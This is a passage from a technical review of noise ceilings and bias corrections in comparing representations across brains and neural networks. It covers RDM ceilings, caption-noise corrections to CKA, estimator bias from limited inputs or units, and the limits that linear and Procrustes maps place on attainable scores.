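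Six years later they corrected the result with a colleague in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity* (Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2020). They explain that the original analysis had averaged the human data across participants to make them comparable with the monkey data, but the ceiling came from the variability between individual participants. It therefore did not represent the maximum score on averaged data and, in their view, should not have been in the original paper.

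The table above shows how much such a mismatch can matter. Take four subjects whose RDMs correlate with each other at 0.25, and a model whose RDM correlates with the true one at 0.71, so that it explains half the variance. The model's average correlation with the individual subjects is 0.35, and its correlation with their average RDM is 0.53. The second number is above the ceiling for individuals, the 0.50 that a perfect model would get, even though the model misses half the variance. With the Berlin recordings, the same mistake would mean comparing 0.390 with a ceiling of 0.193, and the best model would seem to reach twice the ceiling. The maximum for a score against their average RDM is about √0.732, or 0.86.

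Storrs and colleagues developed a ceiling suited to fitted models and repeated the comparison. The best model no longer reached the lower bound, but the difference was not significant. They said that the claim that the model fully explains the human data was overstated, but that the paper's other claims were unaffected.

The ceiling should therefore go through every step that the score goes through. If the score uses individual subjects or only held-out images, the ceiling should too. When researchers fit weights on some images and test on others, distances between images in different test sets never enter the score. With 90 images in five test sets of 18, only 765 of the 4,005 distances count, and Schütt and colleagues restrict the ceiling to the same ones. For example, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* tested models on ten random splits of 165 sounds,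 with 82 test sounds in each. Its ceiling is the correlation between one participant's RDM and the average RDM of the others, computed on the same test sounds and splits.

Even with the same images, the ceiling does not account for error in fitting a model's weights. It measures how well subjects predict one another, and a model whose features contain the right information may still fall short of it if there are too few data to estimate the weights well. When Tan and Deng fitted weights on half of their scenes and tested on the other half, the average score fell from 0.175 to 0.092, and only one of 16 sets of features improved.

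### Which new subjects and images the result applies to

A score depends on which people took part and which images they saw, but researchers are not usually interested in those particular people or images. Schütt and colleagues treat both as random samples from larger populations and estimate how much the score would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new ones.

The score's uncertainty across subjects is simple to estimate. The score is an average over subjects, so its variance is the variance of the subjects' scores divided by the number of subjects. Uncertainty across images is harder to estimate, because each distance involves two images and a model cannot be scored on a single image. Schütt and colleagues use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing images at random from the original set, with replacement, and recomputing the score for each draw. When an image appears more than once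 in a draw, they leave out the distances between its copies, because these are zero in every RDM and every model would get them right.

Drawing subjects and images at the same time gives a variance that is too large, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Drawing only subjects, or only images, counts the noise once each time. If V_s, V_i and V_b are the variances from drawing subjects, images and both, then approximately

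corrected variance = 2(V_s + V_i) − V_b

which contains the variance due to subjects, the variance due to images and the noise once each. In simulations this was accurate from about 20 subjects and 40 images.

Ignoring the choice of images can lead to wrong conclusions about which model is better. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 images and compared them on a small random sample of those images. A test that accounts only for variation between subjects should wrongly declare one model better in 5% of cases, but its error rate rose with the number of subjects, reaching 60% with 40 subjects. On any small sample of images, one model will be slightly ahead by chance, and adding subjects only makes the estimate of that lead more precise.

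The Berlin study shows the same contrast in real data. DINOv2 scored higher than CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and the difference was clear across participants (p = 0.008) but not across scenes (p = 0.13). New viewers of these 55 streets would probably agree more with DINOv2 than with CLIP, but it is uncertain which model would score higher on other streets. The gap between all the models and the ceiling held up in both analyses.

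### What "not significantly below the ceiling" means

Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best one reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1. In *has anyone seen the toolbox* (2014), an announcement of the software, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit advises researchers to stop working on a model once it reaches the ceiling and to get better or more data instead.

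Schütt and colleagues test models against the lower bound and word the result more cautiously. If a model is not significantly below that bound, the data cannot reject the model, and more data would be needed to reveal any remaining faults. This does not show that the model is correct. In a small or noisy study, a poor model may pass because the uncertainty is large. Several models that disagree with one another may also pass.

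Using the lower bound makes the test even easier to pass. In the example with four subjects, the lower bound is 0.35, which is exactly the expected score of the model that explains half the variance, so that model would usually pass. With 20 subjects, the lower bound is 0.46, and the same model would be much more likely to fail. The corrected result for AlexNet should therefore not count as strong evidence either way. The best model scored below the lower bound, so the data do not support the claim that it explains everything, but the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. A confidence interval for the distance between the score and the lower bound is more informative than reporting only whether the difference is significant, because it also indicates how large a shortfall the study could have missed.

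### When networks take the place of subjects

The same calculation works for a group of neural networks. One computes an RDM for each network, compares each RDM with the average of the others, and uses the result as a ceiling for another model. No single RDM can exceed the upper bound on average over the group. But interpreting the result as a noise ceiling assumes that all the networks share one true geometry and that their differences are noise around it.

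Even for people, it is doubtful that disagreement between subjects is all noise. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* counts individual differences between subjects as measurement noise, along with noise from the scanner and the body. Part of what the ceiling excludes may therefore be real structure in one person's brain, much as in the heterogeneous regime that Maier and colleagues describe. One can still argue that much of the disagreement between people is noise, but networks have no trial-to-trial noise. A network's RDM is exact for a given set of images, so every disagreement between two networks is a real difference.

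A network can score within the noise ceiling even when its RDM is uncorrelated with those of half the group. Suppose a group contains two networks with RDM A and two with RDM B, and A and B have a correlation of zero. The average RDM correlates with each network at 0.71, which is the upper bound. Leaving one network out gives a lower bound of 0.45. A fifth network with RDM A correlates perfectly with two members of the group and not at all with the other two, so its average correlation is 0.50. This is above the lower bound, so by the usual reading the fifth network accounts for the group as well as the data allow. If the target is instead a single network with RDM A, the fifth network scores 1, which exceeds the group's upper bound of 0.71.

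One can detect a split like this by checking whether the correlations between all pairs of networks, computed before averaging, fall into two clusters. It also helps to check for near-duplicates, because two networks with the same architecture and training data may resemble each other far more than they resemble the rest. Leaving one out while keeping the other then raises the lower bound, as a disturbance common to all subjects does. The assumption of one shared geometry is most plausible for networks that differ only in their random seed, because their average RDM describes what the training recipe tends to produce.

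## Measurement noise when both systems are neural networks

A trained network gives practically the same activations each time it reads the same input, so its reliability over repeated trials is close to 1. Any noise ceiling computed from those trials is also close to 1, however low the scores are. To get an informative ceiling, researchers have to vary something else, such as the caption that describes a scene or the set of facts they test a model on.

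### How much a network varies between runs

Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When a language model processes text, this order changes with the batch size (the number of texts the hardware processes together), not at random, and an identical batch gives identical activations.

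In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect by running three language models on the same prompts in batches of 4, 8 and 16. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of the activations at the last prompt token were bit-for-bit identical in two of the models, and the third model's typically differed by less than one part in a million. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. A 1% difference between two runs implies that the noise in each run is about 0.005% of the activation's squared length. Even if the mean activation made up 90% of that squared length, the reliability would be about 0.9995.

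Centred kernel alignment (CKA) between two such runs was at least 0.995. Nearest neighbours were slightly less stable, because a tiny change can reorder inputs that are almost equally far away. In bfloat16, two runs shared an average of about 9.7 of each input's ten nearest neighbours.

Text that the model writes itself is an exception. Rounding occasionally changes which token the model picks, and everything after that differs. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the generated text within the first twenty tokens for a quarter of the prompts. Comparing activations on a fixed text avoids this.

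Tan and Deng needed to correct only for noise in the brain recordings, because a network's noise is negligible. A comparison between two networks would therefore need no noise correction.

### Choosing what to repeat

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) suggest a rule for deciding what counts as noise. If a reported result specifies a setting, that setting is part of the question. If the result does not specify it and its possible values are interchangeable, one should average over it.

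Li and Ni apply this to a multiple-choice test. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Researchers report the number of examples, so averaging over it would hide the reversal. Researchers rarely care about the exact wording of the instructions or the order of the answer options, so Li and Ni treat these as noise. Measured with a single wording and order, question difficulty had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model, even though rerunning the same prompt would have given a reliability of 1.

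Under this rule, what counts as noise in representations depends on the purpose of the comparison. If two language models read the same sentences and the question is how well one's activations predict the other's on such sentences, the wording is part of the input, not noise. If each sentence is a caption standing in for a photograph, the wording is noise, because another caption would have served equally well. The sample of inputs is a source of noise whenever the conclusion is meant to hold for other inputs too, and the sample of units is a source of noise if researchers use only some of a layer's units. Training seeds can also serve as repetitions, but using them requires retraining the model.

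### Separating alignment from reliability

Kutlu worked out what caption noise does to CKA between a vision model and a language model. For a scene s, write the activation that a model produces from one observation, such as a caption, as

h = μ(s) + ε

where μ(s) is the model's average activation over all possible captions of the scene and ε is the deviation specific to this caption. The vision model has a similar equation, in which the observations could be different sets of frames from a video clip. Three matrices describe the variation. B is the covariance of the scene means within one model, W is the average covariance of the deviations within one model, and C is the covariance between the two models' scene means.

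The model assumes that captions of the same scene are interchangeable and that their deviations are uncorrelated, which is reasonable if different people wrote them independently. It also assumes that deviations on the image side are uncorrelated with those on the text side.

Averaging r captions leaves B as it is and divides W by r, so the covariance of the average is B + W/r. By the second assumption, the covariance between the two models is C, however many captions one averages. Putting these into the formula for linear CKA gives

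observed CKA = CKA\* × A_x × A_y

with

CKA\* = ‖C‖² / (‖B_x‖ ‖B_y‖) and A = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖

The corrected value, CKA\*, is the CKA between the two sets of scene means. The reliability factor A lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as r grows. If each model had only one unit, CKA would be a squared correlation, A would be the ordinary reliability, and the equation would be the square of Spearman's attenuation formula, which is why the factors appear without a square root.

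CKA\* cannot exceed 1, so the ceiling on the observed CKA is A_x × A_y. Other measures have different ceilings on the same data. For example, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) counts all of the noise, while CKA gives little weight to noise spread thinly over many directions. Suppose the scene means vary in one direction with variance 1, and caption noise has variance 0.1 in each of 100 directions, including that one. The reliability factor for a single caption is then 0.67, so a perfectly aligned, noise-free vision model would reach a CKA of 0.67. But the noise has a total variance of 10, so the best prediction of the language model's activations from the scene would have an FVE of only 1/11, or 0.09.

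Two captions per scene are enough to estimate the reliability factor on the text side. The two captions' deviations are uncorrelated, so the covariance between activations for the first and second captions is B. The covariance of activations for single captions is B + W.

### Why averaging helps more than Spearman–Brown predicts

Kutlu proved that the Spearman–Brown formula never overstates the reliability factor for averaged captions and usually understates it. The proof starts by expanding the factor:

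1/A(r)² = 1 + 2κ₁/r + κ₂/r²

Here κ₂ = ‖W‖²/‖B‖² is the relative size of the noise. κ₁ measures how much the noise lies in the same directions as the differences between scenes. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries in B and W, divided by ‖B‖².

A single caption's reliability determines the sum 2κ₁ + κ₂ but not how it divides between the two terms. Spearman–Brown is correct if W is proportional to B, in which case κ₂ = κ₁². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ₁² cannot exceed κ₂, so this case has the largest κ₁ that the sum allows. The κ₁ term shrinks as 1/r and the κ₂ term as 1/r², so Spearman–Brown puts as much of the noise as possible into the term that averaging reduces more slowly.

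Captions might well differ mostly in directions related to word choice and sentence structure, which have little to do with the scene. For a single-caption factor of 0.50, Spearman–Brown predicts 0.83 for the average of five captions. The true value is 0.94 if none of the noise lies in the directions that distinguish scenes.

### Tests on images and video

Kutlu compared DINOv2-g, a large vision model trained without text, with 16 language models. He used 3,200 test images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with five captions per image. He also used 5,000 video clips from MSR-VTT, with 20 captions and four sets of frames per clip. He chose the tests and their pass criteria before running the main analyses.

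The main test was whether the model could use two captions per scene to predict the CKA after averaging more captions. On MSR-VTT, its predictions for averages of 6, 12 and 18 other captions of the same clips had mean absolute errors of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.004, well within the tolerance of 0.03 even after allowing for sampling error. Spearman–Brown's predictions were too low by 0.012, 0.010 and 0.009 on average, as the proof implies, though the last difference could be due to chance.

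The corresponding test on COCO failed. The mean errors were only 0.009 to 0.014, but their confidence intervals extended beyond the tolerance. The predictions came from one half of the images and the observed values from the other half, which added sampling error. Even the successful test gives limited support to the assumptions, because the equation for averages must hold if captions are interchangeable. The test mainly shows that two captions per clip are enough to estimate the equation's terms precisely.

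The correction made a large difference to the scores:

| Language model | COCO: raw CKA | COCO: caption reliability | COCO: corrected CKA | MSR-VTT: raw CKA | MSR-VTT: caption reliability | MSR-VTT: corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.399 | 0.548 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
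| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

On COCO, every vision model receives the same image file, so the image side has no noise and the caption reliability is the ceiling. Pythia-6.9B's raw score of 0.407 is therefore about two thirds of the highest score it could have reached with single captions. On MSR-VTT, the choice of frames lowers the ceiling slightly further, with a single set of frames having a reliability factor of 0.82 to 0.91, depending on the vision model.

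The correction also changed the ranking of the models. MiniLM-L6 has only 22 million parameters, yet its raw scores were higher than those of all three models with about seven billion. After correction, it fell behind Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and behind Qwen2.5-7B on MSR-VTT. MiniLM-L6 was trained to produce similar activations for sentences with similar meanings, so changing the caption affected it less. That consistency accounts for its entire raw lead over Pythia-6.9B and nearly all of its lead over Qwen2.5-7B, but only part of its lead over BLOOM-7B1, which still scored clearly lower after the correction.

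Changes in reliability with model size can also be mistaken for changes in similarity to vision models. Within the Pythia family, raw CKA fell as the models grew, but falling caption reliability accounted for the decline on both datasets. From the smallest model to the largest, corrected CKA rose slightly on COCO and was flat on MSR-VTT. In the BLOOM family, raw CKA on COCO rose with size, but about two thirds of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) came from better reliability.

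Caption noise also lowers the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Averaging five captions per COCO image raised Pythia-6.9B's score from 0.118 to 0.211, and averaging 20 per MSR-VTT clip raised it from 0.038 to 0.154. Huh and colleagues used one caption per picture, so caption noise probably explains part of the shortfall in their score of 0.16. Kutlu's equation applies only to linear CKA, and no similar formula gives the nearest-neighbour score for unlimited captions.

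### What the corrected value describes

Kutlu's corrected CKA compares DINOv2-g's representation of a scene with the language model's average representation of the captions people would write for it, which is different from the language model's representation of the scene itself. If the annotators' instructions encourage them to name objects and ignore the background, every caption will omit the background. Averaging more captions will not restore it, because the omission is part of μ(s) rather than noise. The corrected values for COCO and MSR-VTT therefore reflect different ways of writing captions as well as different scenes.

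A corrected value below 1 can thus still reflect a limit of the captions. Kutlu also compared the scores with the agreement between vision models. On COCO, the best-matching vision model from another family had a CKA of 0.679 with DINOv2-g, only slightly higher than Pythia-6.9B's corrected 0.672. On MSR-VTT the gap was larger, with 0.684 for the best vision model and 0.546 for Pythia-6.9B. These comparisons are reference points and depend heavily on the choice of vision model. One family of vision models had a CKA of only 0.12 to 0.14 with DINOv2-g.

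The correction also becomes unreliable when the reliability factor is close to zero. At the fifth layer of Pythia-160M, the raw CKA on COCO was 0.004 and the corrected value was 0.919. Noise leaves less than 1% of such a score's possible range, so a tiny error in the estimate could greatly change the result. Kutlu advises against interpreting it.

Li and Ni found the same problem when they correlated two measures of how difficult images are to learn within each of 100 image classes. Some of the estimated reliabilities were near or below zero, and Spearman's correction gave correlations above 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, the largest being about 24,000. They proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite under general conditions, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero.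 They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller but keeps it bounded.

### When both models receive the same sample

Kutlu's second assumption fails if two language models are given the same caption. Its particular wording affects both models, so their deviations are correlated and raise the covariance between the models. Among all 120 pairs of his language models, the median raw CKA on COCO was 0.574 when both were given the same caption and 0.193 when they were given different captions of the same image. On MSR-VTT, the medians were 0.525 and 0.070.

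The 0.574 figure is a fair measure of how similarly two models represent English sentences, but it would be a misleading benchmark for agreement between vision and language models, which never share a caption. For that comparison, Kutlu gives the two language models separate captions and corrects for reliability, which produces a median of 0.865 on COCO and 0.763 on MSR-VTT.

A sample of facts can play the same role as a sample of captions. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared how 14 language models distinguish true from false statements about 33 kinds of facts, such as people's mother tongues and the continents that places belong to. For each kind, he took 60 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the last word made them true or false. He recorded the activations at the final full stop and found the direction in which the two members of a pair differed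 most. The cosines between the 33 directions form a table of 528 distinct numbers, and he correlated these tables between models, much as one would two representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs).

Another sample of 60 pairs would give slightly different directions. To estimate reliability, he drew four samples for each model and averaged the six correlations between the resulting tables. The reliabilities ranged from 0.764 to 0.917 when he used only the kinds of facts on which a model separated true from false reasonably well, and from 0.586 to 0.871 when he included all kinds. OLMo-2-1B's reliability rose from 0.586 to 0.905 when he restricted it to the 13 kinds it separated best in one of its samples. For the other kinds, there was little difference between true and false to detect, so the directions were mostly noise.

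The attenuation formula gives a ceiling of √(0.764 × 0.917), or 0.84, for the pair made up of the least and most reliable models. The scores and reliabilities both come from one sample per model, so no Spearman–Brown correction is needed.

After dividing by the ceilings, the correlation averaged 0.798 across all 91 pairs of models and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. If the ceilings are right, the remaining shortfall comes from the models arranging these kinds of facts somewhat differently, not from the sample of facts. Models from the same family agreed more closely (0.861 on average) than models from different families (0.786). The individual ceilings are less certain than the averages suggest, because each reliability is estimated from only six correlations and covers the facts that one model knows, while a score covers the facts that both know.

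Vicidomini took these scores from different samples for the two models. Using the same sample raised the correlation by 0.035 (standard error 0.016) for the one pair of models he tested. The effect was much larger in Kutlu's comparison, where giving both models the same caption roughly tripled CKA on COCO. A likely reason is that each of Vicidomini's directions uses 60 pairs of sentences, which already averages out most of the peculiarities of any one pair.

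### Bias from too few inputs

Noise in the inputs lowers CKA, but having too few inputs raises it. One can compute linear CKA from two tables, K and L, which contain the dot products between each model's centred activations for every pair of inputs:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums include the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself. Diagonal entries are large in any model, so they are similar in the two tables even if the models have nothing in common. With n inputs, n of the n² entries are on the diagonal, so this false similarity matters most when n is small.

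Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with independent random numbers. For n inputs and two models with d₁ and d₂ units, the expected CKA is approximately

1 / √[(1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)]

With 4,096 units in each model, ordinary CKA between independent random activations is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have units, so the inflation should be smaller, but it can still be misleading. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, which studies how to tell whether one language model was derived from another, found that ordinary CKA substantially overestimates similarity when there are many units and few inputs.

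The usual remedy, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match:

S(K, L) = 1/(n(n − 3)) × Σ K′ᵢⱼL′ᵢⱼ, summed over i ≠ j

debiased CKA = S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) × S(L, L))

where K′ and L′ are the tables after the adjusted centring. For unrelated models the result is close to 0 and can be negative, as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out. Kutlu's estimates already include this correction. Gröger and colleagues obtained nearly the same values in simulations with a method based on shuffling the inputs, which also works for other measures.

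### Bias from too few units

Using only some of a system's units has the opposite effect. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low by a factor of about

1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/d₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/d₂)]

where d₁ and d₂ are now the numbers of sampled units. The effective dimensionality γ is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the full population's principal directions. It equals 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. With 50 sampled units from each of two identical populations of this kind, debiased CKA would be about 0.34 instead of 1. The denominator causes the error, because it compares each system with itself and so pairs every sampled unit with itself. The numerator pairs units from different systems and has no such terms.

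Chun and colleagues developed an estimator that leaves out both kinds of self-pairs and tested it on recordings from two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into separate groups, between which the true CKA should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1 and fell further with fewer electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with very few. Chun and colleagues also explain that the problem is easy to miss because debiased CKA correctly gives 0 for unrelated random data with any number of units, so it can look insensitive to that number. It gives the correct value in this case because the error is proportional to the true CKA, which is 0.

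Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, trace the error to the principal directions. With few units, the weaker directions of the sample become mixtures of many directions of the full population. They compared the activations of a layer in ResNet18, an image-recognition network, with random samples of its units and found that CKA was misleadingly low when the samples were small. They also developed a method for estimating the population's CKA from a small sample. It assumes that the population's variances follow a power law, and it can recover only the strongest directions.

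A researcher comparing two artificial networks usually has every unit in both layers, so there are no unsampled units to correct for and debiased CKA is enough. The correction for units is useful if the researcher has sampled units to save computing time. It also makes sense if a layer's units are treated as a sample from a much wider network, but the result then describes that hypothetical network. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the estimator that corrects for units stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA, when the models shared a real signal, but it varied widely around 0 when there was no signal.

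None of these corrections is perfect. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance, which is the numerator and denominator terms of CKA combined by addition and subtraction instead of division:

distance² = S(K, K) + S(L, L) − 2S(K, L)

With the same corrections for self-pairs, this distance does have an unbiased estimator. The bound on its error depends on 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of units sampled from the two models. The rate at which the bound shrinks does not depend on how complex the inputs are. With 300 inputs and 2,048 sampled units per model, doubling the inputs would reduce this sum by 39%, while doubling the units in both models would reduce it by only 11%. The distance is 0 for a perfect match, but it has no fixed upper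 limit and changes with the scale of the activations, so it cannot directly replace CKA as a score between 0 and 1.

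## Limits set by the map between the models

Even when neither model is noisy, the best attainable score depends on which maps the researcher allows. An unrestricted map between two language models can in principle reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1, regardless of what the models have learned. A ceiling is therefore informative only for a stated class of maps, such as all linear maps.

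### The best score any function could reach

Suppose the map can be any function f of the source activation x. For a given x, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average target activation over all inputs that produce x. This average is the conditional mean, E[y | x], and for any f

E‖y − f(x)‖² = E‖y − E[y | x]‖² + E‖E[y | x] − f(x)‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on f, and the second is zero when f is the conditional mean. So

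maximum FVE = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

where Var adds up the variances of all entries. As an example, take four equally common inputs for which a one-entry target has the values 0, 2, 10 and 12. If the source gives the first two inputs the same activation, and likewise the last two, the best predictions are 1, 1, 11 and 11. Their variance is 25 and the target's is 26, so no map can exceed 0.96.

If every input has its own source activation, the conditional mean of any deterministic target equals y, so the maximum is 1. This is usually the case for two language models given the same text. A caption that fits many photographs, however, gives them all the same source activation, so a map from captions to a vision model's activations has a maximum below 1.

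### Why the unrestricted maximum is 1 for language models

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost always holds for the function from a prompt to the activation at its last token. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, in which a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones.
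- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have.
- The starting weights come from a continuous probability distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two prompts share a last-token activation is zero. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Some weights give the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the set with probability 1, and gradient steps keep the distribution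 of weights continuous, so this remains true after training.

Real training departs from these conditions. The proof does not cover clipped weights or gradients, or low-precision training, as von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. Tests still support the result. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two prompts with the same activation. Von Strauss also found no identical activations in Llama-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits made a small number coincide. The result also applies only to actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because several of their components give the same output for different input vectors.

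Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until the activation matches, then moves to the next token. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Running the target model on the recovered text would then reproduce its activations exactly, for an FVE of 1. This whole procedure is a function of the source activations, but its success is not evidence that the two models share structure. It would work equally well if the source had random weights, because the theorem also covers models before training.

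A few thousand examples would not be enough to learn such a function. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-token activations among 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart. A map that makes very different predictions for two activations this close must be extremely steep. Practical maps are much more restricted, and each restriction has its own ceiling.

### When the source has fewer dimensions than the target

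A linear map from a source with p entries can only produce predictions in a p-dimensional flat subset of the target's space. Among all such subsets, the one closest to the target's activations on average passes through their mean and contains their p leading principal directions, those with the most variance. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the target's variances along its principal directions, then

linear FVE ≤ (λ₁ + … + λ_p) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

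Suppose the target has 4,096 dimensions, the source has 2,048, and the target's variances fall as 1/i. The sum of 1/i is 8.20 over the first 2,048 terms and 8.90 over all 4,096, so the limit is 8.20/8.90, or 0.92. The limit would be 0.50 if all the variances were equal and above 0.999 if they fell as 1/i².

The limit applies only when mapping from the narrower model to the wider one. If the variance of the i-th principal component of Llama-3.2-1B (width 2,048) fell as 1/i, a linear map from Gemma-3-1B (width 1,152) could explain at most 0.93 of Llama's variance, while a map from Llama to Gemma would have no such limit. A difference in scores between the two directions therefore does not show that one model contains more information than the other.

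A linear map can fall short of this upper bound, but reaches it if the source linearly encodes the target's leading directions perfectly. Nonlinear maps can exceed it because their predictions don't have to lie in a flat subset.

### When the map can only rotate and rescale

A Procrustes map allows one rotation (or reflection) and, in its scaled form, one overall scale factor. It cannot stretch some directions more than others, so it has a lower ceiling whenever the two models distribute their variance differently.

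To derive the ceiling, subtract the means and write the map as ŷ = cQx, where Q is the rotation and c is the scale factor. Let T_x and T_y be the total variances of the source and target. The squared error is

T_y − 2c × trace(Q Cov(x, y)) + c² T_x

The best rotation makes the trace equal to N, the sum of the singular values of Cov(x, y). The best scale factor is then N / T_x, which gives

Procrustes FVE = N² / (T_x T_y)

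How large can N be? At best, the rotation turns each principal direction of the source onto the target direction of the same rank and finds the two perfectly correlated. If μᵢ is the source's variance along its i-th direction, their covariance is √(λᵢμᵢ), so

Procrustes FVE ≤ (Σ √(λᵢμᵢ))² / (Σλᵢ × Σμᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this limit equals 1 only if the target and source variances are proportional. With target variances of 9 and 1 and source variances of 1 and 1, the limit is 4² / (10 × 2), or 0.80. A linear map could reach 1 by stretching the first direction by a factor of 3.

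Over thousands of dimensions the difference can be much larger. In this table the target has 4,096 dimensions and variances that fall as 1/i.

| Source dimensions | Source variances | Linear limit | Scaled Procrustes limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Fall as 1/i | 1 | 1 |
| 4,096 | Fall as 1/i² | 1 | 0.46 |
| 4,096 | All equal | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2,048 | Fall as 1/i | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2,048 | All equal | 0.92 | 0.44 |

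A Procrustes score of 0.40 would therefore be close to the maximum in the third row but far below the maximum in the first. Both limits are easy to check because they depend only on the variances within each model.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has a similar limit because stretching individual directions also changes it. For the third row, CKA can be at most 0.11, even if each set of activations is an invertible linear function of the other.

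Some researchers also leave out the scale factor. If the source and target have equal total variance and ρ is the square root of the FVE with scaling, the FVE with rotation alone is 2ρ − 1, which is (1 − ρ)² lower than with scaling. This is because the best predictions have less variance than the target when the models match imperfectly, and a rotation cannot shrink them.

### The cost of limited data

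So far, the limits describe the best map in a class, but researchers have to estimate the map from a sample. Take an ordinary least-squares fit with p source entries and n independent training pairs, and let σ² be the variance of one target entry that the best linear map leaves unexplained. The estimated weights have random errors with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the n × p matrix of training inputs. On a new input, these errors add

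σ² × trace(Σ E[(XᵀX)⁻¹])

to the expected squared error, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the expected inverse is Σ⁻¹ / (n − p − 1), so the addition is σ²p / (n − p − 1). The same factor applies to every target entry, which gives, approximately,

measured FVE = 1 − (1 − true FVE) × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

With p = 2,048 and a true FVE of 0.80, the results are:

| Training pairs | Growth in unexplained variance | Measured FVE |
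|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5.54 times | −0.11 |
| 4,096 | 2.00 times | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 times | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 1.02 times | 0.80 |

With 10,000 pairs, the same map would score about 0.84 on its training data, so the true value lies between the two scores. The loss is proportional to the unexplained variance. If the target were an exact linear function of the source, slightly more than p pairs would give a perfect score.

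Ognev and colleagues used 1.7 million token positions, which would make this loss negligible if the positions were independent. Neighbouring tokens share a context, however, so the effective sample size is smaller. At the other extreme, for most of the models that Sudakov and colleagues used, the activations have more entries than there were training conversations, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

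A ridge penalty is the usual remedy for overfitting. It adds α times the sum of squared weights to the training error, which multiplies the fitted weight along a source direction of variance μ by nμ / (nμ + α). This removes most of the weight on low-variance directions but little of the weight on high-variance ones. In an ordinary fit, every direction adds about σ²/n to the prediction error, whether or not it carries information about the target. Shrinking the low-variance directions avoids most of the error they would add, but also suppresses any real signal in them. Researchers choose α on data held out from both fitting and testing.

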